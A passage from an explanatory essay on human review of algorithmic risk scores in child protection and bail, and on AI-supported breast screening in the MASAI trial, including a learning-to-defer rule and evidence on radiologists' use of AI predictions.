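Overrides can reduce a racial gap in one agency but widen it in another by turning fair recommendations into less fair decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Alex Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where the racial gap grew after judges began to see risk scores. Among defendants rated low or moderate risk, judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the scores more closely.

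### Why the screeners caught errors

Unlike the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the screeners had information that the score left out. In one case that Cheng and colleagues observed, a family scored only 11, but the caller had described drug use by the mother of four children, some of whom had serious dental problems. The screener recommended an investigation.

The Greek teachers had a checklist that showed the right mark and still gave marks too close to the wrong one, so extra information cannot be the whole explanation. The order of the steps probably helped too. In Allegheny County, the screener makes a recommendation before running the tool, and in Colorado the team hears the allegation first, whereas the Greek teachers saw the wrong mark before they gave their own.

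Many of Allegheny's screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to assess a family without it. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) finds that less experienced staff at a child abuse hotline followed the scores more closely than senior staff who had made these decisions before the tool was introduced. This is worrying because every agency eventually replaces the staff who have worked without the software. The county could preserve the ability to assess families unaided by withholding the score from new screeners for their first months and hiding it in some cases after that.

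Time and supervision probably also matter. Staff in Allegheny County had time to look through the records, and discussions in Colorado took at least 15 minutes in about a quarter of cases, whereas Cigna's doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each claim. In Allegheny County, at least two people read each report, and they often asked colleagues about difficult ones. But the second reader, the supervisor, also sees the score and is therefore less independent than the first.

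No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so nobody knows which matters most. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the tool did not explain its scores. An explanation might have exposed the fault, for example by listing "no earlier reports" for a family with many. It might also have persuaded screeners they didn't need to open the records.

Reviewers who disagree with a score haven't always weighed it carefully. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they paid attention only to very high or very low scores. When a score contradicted their view, they tended to explain it away by saying that the tool relied too much on the past or lacked context, and they rarely changed their decision. Because these criticisms are often true, caseworkers can easily use them to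 dismiss a score that is right.

### Objections and the agencies' replies

Critics say these tools mistake poverty for neglect. A letter published alongside Giammarise's *Can an algorithm help keep kids safe?* (2018) in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette points out that a family reported because it is poor will often still be poor a year later. Someone may then report it again, which would make a model that predicts new reports seem right. Predicting foster care placement has a similar weakness, because the agency influences who enters foster care.

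Allegheny County replies that receiving public benefits lowered the score for 45% of families, compared with similar families who did not receive them. It has since stopped using benefits data. The objection still partly stands because other records, such as those on public mental health care, can reveal that a family is poor. But screeners see many of the same records, so the problem would remain without the tool.

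Some critics, including the political scientist Virginia Eubanks and the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, fear that a county short of money will eventually let the tool decide alone. Allegheny's managers say the tool never fully automates a decision. The county also commissioned an ethical review before the launch and an independent evaluation after it, according to *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021). These safeguards are useful, but a future county government could still change the policy. There is a strong reason to keep it, because the tool would produce a wider racial gap by itself.

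Parents also have little chance to challenge a score. In Colorado, the facts the model could use are public, but an agreement between its designers and the county keeps secret which ones it does use. Even the staff don't learn why a score is high. A family the county decides not to investigate may never know anyone reported them. Secrecy is harder to defend here than in fraud detection because most of the score reflects past contact with the agency, which parents can't change.

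The "mandatory" label puts pressure on supervisors to investigate, but the Colorado trial suggests that such pressure may add little once staff can see the score. When teams worked without the tool, the children who scored 20 but whom they did not investigate went on to have more harm-related hospital visits than average, by almost 0.6 standard deviations. With the tool, the difference was only 0.1, so the teams were already finding most of the children whom a rule would have caught. The number of such children was small, and Allegheny's staff may behave differently. The county could test this by removing the label, but not the score, from a random half of the reports that carry it and comparing the children's hospital records.

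## Breast cancer screening in Sweden

Unlike child-protection agencies, which rarely learn whether they were right to leave a family alone, breast screening programmes often learn within about two years if radiologists missed a cancer, because it tends to cause symptoms or show up at the next screening. This feedback let researchers in Sweden test, in a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, whether software can safely determine how much human attention each examination gets.

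### Two readers for every mammogram

Sweden invites about a million women a year for a mammogram (a breast X-ray), and two radiologists read each one, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Mammography Screening Supported by AI Found to Be Safe* (2023). *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) describes a similar programme in Norway, where two radiologists independently give each breast a score from 1 (no sign of cancer) to 5. If either gives a 2 or higher, radiologists discuss the case and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. In 2024 the Norwegian programme recalled 3.2% of women and found cancer in 0.63%, so about four out of five recalls were false alarms.

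A false alarm causes anxiety, takes about an hour of a radiologist's time, and sometimes leads to an unnecessary invasive procedure. A missed cancer is much worse, because it can grow and spread before anyone treats it. Doctors call a cancer that appears between two screenings an interval cancer. Even with two readers, screening in Germany found only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

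Half of the readings in Norway took 25 seconds or less, compared with the two minutes a Canadian officer spends on a visa application. But a radiologist has all the evidence on one screen and years of practice reading mammograms. A short review is a bad sign mainly when the reviewer could not have seen the evidence in that time.

### How the MASAI trial worked

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial enrolled women at four Swedish screening sites from April 2021 to December 2022. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes its design. After a woman had her mammogram, a computer randomly assigned her to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read the mammogram without AI.

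In the other group, a program called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 to 10 the software also marked suspicious areas on the image. Radiologists then decided whom to recall.

The software triaged mammograms and gave recommendations, but at least one radiologist read every mammogram. A low score meant that one radiologist read it instead of two, whereas a faulty welfare application with a low risk score may never reach an investigator. The danger was that the single radiologist would see the low score and look less carefully.

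### What the trial found

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table's detection rates for the full trial come from *Augmentation or erosion?*.

| Result | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
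| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly not recalled | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers (roughly 82 cases against 93), but the difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, which they did. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported reading is not much worse at preventing interval cancers, but does not establish whether it is better.

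The software also reduced the number of readings by 44%. In an interim analysis of about 80,000 women, radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the control group. They found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the control group, with 617 and 614 false alarms respectively. At a minute per reading, a generous estimate, the AI group saved about 615 hours. Its 44 extra recalls would have taken up about 44 of those hours.

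Radiologists' total workload falls by much less than 44%. Hovda and colleagues calculate that radiologists at Norwegian breast centres spend only about 9% of their working time reading mammograms, so halving that time would free less than 5%. If AI raised Norway's recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra tests would take more time than the software saved.

### Were the extra cancers dangerous?

With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. Women were assigned to the groups at random, so both groups probably started with about the same number of cancers. Most of the extra cancers found with AI therefore probably had counterparts in the control group that went unnoticed and caused no symptoms for two years.

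Some of these cancers will turn up at the next screening, when they may be harder to treat. Others might never have harmed anyone, and finding them, which doctors call overdiagnosis, leads to unnecessary surgery. In the interim analysis, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ, meaning they had not yet grown into the surrounding tissue, and some cancers of this kind never do.

An expert panel is more optimistic in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. It points out that most of the additional cancers in the larger analysis of detection were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. But the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths, so the benefit remains uncertain. Comparing the two groups at their next screening would help, because more cancers in the control group would mean the software had found real ones early.

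### Who should decide which case

Computer scientists call the general idea behind such designs learning to defer. Software learns to decide cases and also to recognise which ones it should hand to a person. Each case goes to whichever decider has the lower expected loss, which is the probability of each possible error multiplied by how bad that error would be. The person's time counts as a loss too. For a case *x*, the rule is to choose the person if

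*H*(*x*) + *c*(*x*) < *S*(*x*)

where *H*(*x*) is the expected loss from the person's errors, *S*(*x*) is the expected loss from the software's errors and *c*(*x*) is the cost of the person's time.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that, when all errors are equally bad and time is not counted, the software should defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the software's best guess. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) explains that an approach from 1970 did not model what happens to a case after the software passes it on. This is a serious omission if the person who receives the case is often wrong.

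Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, a missed cancer as 100 and a radiologist's reading time as 0.02. The table applies the rule to three imaginary mammograms. The software recalls the woman whenever recalling her has the lower expected loss.

| Chance of cancer | Software's choice and loss | Radiologist's error rates on such images | Radiologist's loss, including time | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
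| 0.01% | No recall, 0.01 | Misses 30% of cancers, recalls 0.2% of healthy women | 0.025 | Software |
| 2% | Recall, 0.98 | Misses 20%, recalls 10% | 0.52 | Radiologist |
| 60% | Recall, 0.40 | Misses 2%, recalls 50% | 1.42 | Software |

For the first mammogram, the radiologist's errors would do slightly less harm than the software's (0.005 against 0.01), but not enough to justify her time. For the second, she can identify most of the healthy women whom the software would recall. For the third, involving her makes the outcome worse, because she will occasionally decide against a necessary recall.

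The rule applies equally to adverse and favourable decisions. It would let software refuse a loan as well as approve one if that lowered expected losses, so reserving denials for humans needs some other justification, such as the applicant's right to be heard.

MASAI used software more cautiously, only to decide whether a second reading was worthwhile. With the same costs, if one reader misses 30% of cancers and two miss 20%, a second reading is worthwhile when the chance of cancer is above 0.2%. The average woman in the Norwegian programme is well above that, so it makes sense to read every mammogram twice if nobody can tell which ones are less likely to show cancer. Once software can identify a large group below 0.2%, second readings for that group are mostly wasted.

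### Knowing the person's errors

To apply the rule, an organisation must know how often its staff are wrong on each kind of case. Mozannar and Sontag train their system on past cases that include both the expert's decision and the right answer. They also show why the software should be trained to complement the expert. If radiologists are excellent at one kind of image, a simple model does better by specialising in the others than by being passable at everything.

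People's error rates also change during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in workshops. They correctly cleared 83% of the healthy cases in the early morning but only 72% by late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks whether an expert's recent decisions were right and sends fewer cases to an expert who is getting tired. It outperformed ordinary learning to defer, though only with simulated experts. A real system would also need quick feedback, and radiologists don't find out within hours that they missed a cancer.

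*Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, which models the British screening programme, finds that replacing both readers with AI saves £160 per woman, while replacing one saves £31. Keeping one reader gains 0.0001 years of healthy life per woman. That is worth £2 at the model's threshold of £20,000 per year of healthy life, so replacing both readers is more cost-effective in the model. A Swedish model, *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, similarly finds that using AI alone for low-risk women saves the most on screening, but it cuts the health gain by about half.

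These results depend on assumptions about how well AI reads alone, which MASAI did not test. Hovda and colleagues think the AI Act's requirement of human oversight currently limits programmes to replacing one reader with AI. They think a clearer definition of oversight might allow AI to read low-risk mammograms alone. Article 14 arguably allows this already, since it does not require a person to look at every case.

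### Better predictions without better diagnoses

Giving a radiologist AI predictions doesn't always help. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists diagnose chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist read X-rays with no other information, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The predictions were probabilities that the patient had certain conditions. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because no definitive test exists for most of these conditions.

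The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their answers 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The clinical history, which the AI did not use, reduced their errors by 4%. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. They also made unsure radiologists more accurate and confident ones less accurate.

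Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they were reading.

The second mistake is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose that 20% of patients with a certain complaint have a lung infection, and that a shadow on the X-ray raises the chance to 50%. A radiologist sees the shadow and estimates 50%. The AI detects the same shadow and also gives 50%. Its estimate adds no new evidence, so she should stay at 50%. If she treats it as separate evidence, she multiplies the odds by four a second time and arrives at 80%. If she makes both mistakes and gives the AI only half its proper weight, she arrives at 67%, which is still too high.

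Radiologists can do worse with AI than without it if they double count information that they and the AI share, but giving the AI too little weight would not by itself have had this effect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, that the value of assistance depends on both the AI's accuracy and how much its information overlaps with the person's.

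Agarwal and colleagues then added a third option to the routing rule, a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. For most cases the best choice was either the radiologist alone or the AI alone. This counts against the most common design in other fields, where a person sees a score in every case and then decides. If the radiologists had combined the information correctly, the rule would have sent many more cases to a radiologist with AI. But they had already been trained on the AI, including with 50 example cases, and bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference.

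### Why the software helped in Sweden

In MASAI, radiologists made far fewer readings and still found more cancers. Dropping second readings can't by itself increase detection, so the scores and marks must have helped the remaining readers. The trial can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the marks, because no group received only one of them.

The marks are the more likely explanation. A radiologist who overlooked a small spot can look again once the software has marked it and judge for herself, but a probability alone gives her nothing to check. Other trials fit this pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews one in which software that pointed out suspicious growths during colonoscopies raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a test of open-ended diagnosis, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%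 and those without it 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now an old model, but its accuracy had little to do with the doctors' failure to benefit from it.

Another way to avoid double counting is to hide the software's result at first. In ScreenTrustCAD, another breast screening study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's score, and cases with a high score went to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had noticed anything. This keeps their judgement independent, but both still have to read every mammogram. In the British model, adding AI to two readers produced the largest health gain but cost an extra £73 per woman.

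### Loss of skill

A reviewer who always works with software may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. In examinations done without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their clinics began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards.

*Augmentation or erosion?* treats this as a warning sign, not proof. The finding comes from a single before-and-after study, so the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed, and nobody knows how long such an effect would last. In the randomised trials, AI raised detection by 9 to 14 percentage points, more than the 6 points lost in this study. If those gains hold in routine use, patients are better off as long as the software works.

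The main reason for keeping a person involved is to catch the software's mistakes. A doctor who has stopped noticing adenomas without a prompt will probably also miss those the software fails to mark, and the detection rate with AI can still look excellent.

MASAI provides little evidence about this risk because it enrolled women for only 20 months. Radiologists who start their careers with the software will also do fewer readings than their predecessors, and hardly any without seeing a score. A programme could hide the score and marks in a small random share of cases, as with the child-protection screeners. If a second radiologist also read those mammograms, the results would show whether unaided detection was falling.

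### What other fields lack

Screening programmes can learn about both false alarms and missed cancers. Further tests show whether a recalled woman has cancer, and most dangerous cancers in women who weren't recalled are eventually found. Banks and welfare offices learn the outcomes of only some of their decisions. Without the missing outcomes, they can't estimate the losses in the routing rule and are mostly guessing when they decide which cases need a person.

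The radiologist and the woman being screened also both want to find a dangerous cancer without needless tests. A programme short of staff may be tempted to cut readings too far, but it gains nothing from missing a tumour, whereas an insurer saves money each time its clinicians approve a denial. A false alarm is also easier to correct than a false accusation of fraud, because the tests that follow a recall are meant to check whether it was justified.

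Radiologists train for years on images whose diagnosis is known, and in standard screening a second radiologist reads each image independently. Few benefits officers or fraud analysts get similar training or independent review, and many would struggle to say what share of their past decisions were wrong.

Randomised trials are rare too, apart from a few in child protection and bail, and even a good one needs repeating as conditions change. British researchers who installed Google's mammography software at 12 sites had to reset its thresholds because the images differed too much from those in earlier tests, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. They detected the problem because they were monitoring the scores. An immigration department or an insurer could do the same. It could also randomly assign cases to different forms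 of review without refusing anyone who would otherwise have been approved, for example by having a second person review some of the proposed refusals.
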